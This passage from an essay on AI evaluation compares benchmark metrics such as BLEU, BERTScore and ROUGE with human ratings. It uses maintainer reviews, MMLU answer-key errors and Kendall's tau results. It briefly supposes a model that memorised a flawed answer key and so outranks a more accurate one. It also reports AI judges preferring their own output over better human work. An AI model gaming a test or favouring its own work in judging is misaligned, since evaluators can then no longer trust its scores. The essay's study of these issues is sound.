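Reviewer inconsistency doesn't seem to explain the gap between the models' test results and the maintainers' judgments. The maintainers did reject about 15 of the 47 human patches, all of which their projects had already accepted, and this gives some support to the common reply that the experts might be wrong and the metric right. But they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of these rejections were probably about finishing touches. When METR changed the criterion from acceptance to this 80% threshold, the models' adjusted results were still only about half as high as on the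 tests.

Answer keys also contain human mistakes. The journalist Timothy Lee writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, contain errors. If the key is wrong on all of those questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, while a model that had memorized the key would score 100% and rank higher despite being less accurate. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so faulty questions could easily affect their order.

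Such flaws may be common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's staff reviewed eight other benchmarks in October 2026, verified one, and judged three to be flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

For many years, machine translation researchers used BLEU as their standard metric. It measures how many short sequences of words in a machine's translation also appear in a human one. In 2006, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn argued that a better BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. A correct translation can use different words from the human one, and a wrong translation can share most of the human one's phrases.

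Despite that criticism, a metric can sometimes be a better guide than human ratings, as Wei and Jia (2021) showed in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*. They assume that human ratings are right on average. But individual ratings vary a lot, so a small sample can put two systems in the wrong order by chance. A metric's average varies much less, although it may be wrong about a particular pair of systems no matter how many translations it scores.

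Suppose the true difference between two systems is $\delta$, the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each system gets $n$ ratings. The chance that the human averages come out in the wrong order is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If one system is 2 points better on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation is 25, people get the order wrong 29% of the time with 100 ratings per system and 4% of the time with 1,000. A metric that got one such pair in ten wrong would be a better guide than the smaller sample and a worse one than the larger.

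Systems of nearly equal quality are hard to tell apart with human ratings at any realistic cost. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a 1-point difference takes at least 10,000 ratings, even from an annotator who rates each translation with perfect consistency. In a 2019 translation contest, the top five Chinese–English systems were within 3 points of each other. Wei and Jia also describe a contest in which human ratings of two systems disagreed with most of the metrics, but agreed with them when people evaluated the systems again.

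Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the raters answer the wrong question. Wei and Jia mention an earlier contest in which the systems ranked differently on grammar than on meaning. Professional linguists also notice problems that paid online raters miss. Somebody has to decide which raters and which questions to use when judging whether a translation is good.

The same difficulty gets worse as AI systems take on longer jobs. Timothy Lee points out that people may disagree about whether a long project went well even after it is finished. When experts disagree because they want different things, an average of their ratings hides the disagreement, and so does a metric that matches the average.

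### Where metrics agree with people

Some metrics rank systems nearly as well as a large group of human raters. Wei and Jia examined 1,324 pairs of translation systems, drawn from 261 systems in contests held between 2016 and 2019, and 136 pairs of text summarization systems, drawn from 17 systems. The table shows how often each way of ranking disagreed with the human order. For the first row, they simulated a repeat of the human evaluation by resampling the ratings.

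| Way of ranking the systems | Translation: pairs in the wrong order | Summaries: pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the human evaluation | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 33.0% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | not tested |
| ROUGE | not tested | 29.6% |

BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words in a translation with those in a human version, so it can give credit for synonyms. On translations, it was about as accurate as 600 human ratings per system, so a team that can afford only 200 ratings would probably do better with BERTScore. The contests collected more than 1,300 ratings per system, and with that many, human evaluation was still more accurate.

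On summaries, the same metric got a third of the pairs wrong. ROUGE, which also measures shared word sequences, was only slightly better. A metric's good results on one task are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even when it compares a text with a human version in both. The translation systems in the study are also old, and a metric that could tell them apart may not do so for newer systems, which make fewer and subtler mistakes.

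Metrics usually agree with people less about single answers than about whole systems. Ryan and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do minus the share it puts in the opposite order. They tried up to 48 existing metrics on each of five tasks. The best one had a $\tau$ of 0.327 for the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers, 0.138 for suggested code and 0.074 for travel plans. Without ties, the metric would have ordered about 66%, 57% and 54% of pairs as people did, compared with 50% for guessing.

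They then built new metrics by combining existing ones with the verdicts of AI judges, using fewer than 100 human ratings to set the weights. The new metrics did better on most tasks, with a $\tau$ of 0.382 for product descriptions and 0.365 for travel plans. Even at 0.382, a metric would put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. With a different language model as the judge, $\tau$ for travel plans was −0.034, slightly worse than guessing.

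A metric that is poor at comparing single answers can still compare systems well, because random errors tend to cancel in an average over thousands of answers. Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one system, such as those of a judge who prefers long answers. AI judges may also favour their own work. In November tests at Epoch, Hong found that models doing research tasks preferred their own output to better work by people.

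An imperfect metric can be the best guide available, but this has to be shown for each task. BERTScore met this standard for the translation systems of 2016 to 2019, because it beat a human evaluation of the size that many teams could afford. Complexity was worse than chance as a guide to the accuracy of explanations. A researcher who followed it would have picked the intact explanation 32% of the time, compared with 50% for one who chose at random.
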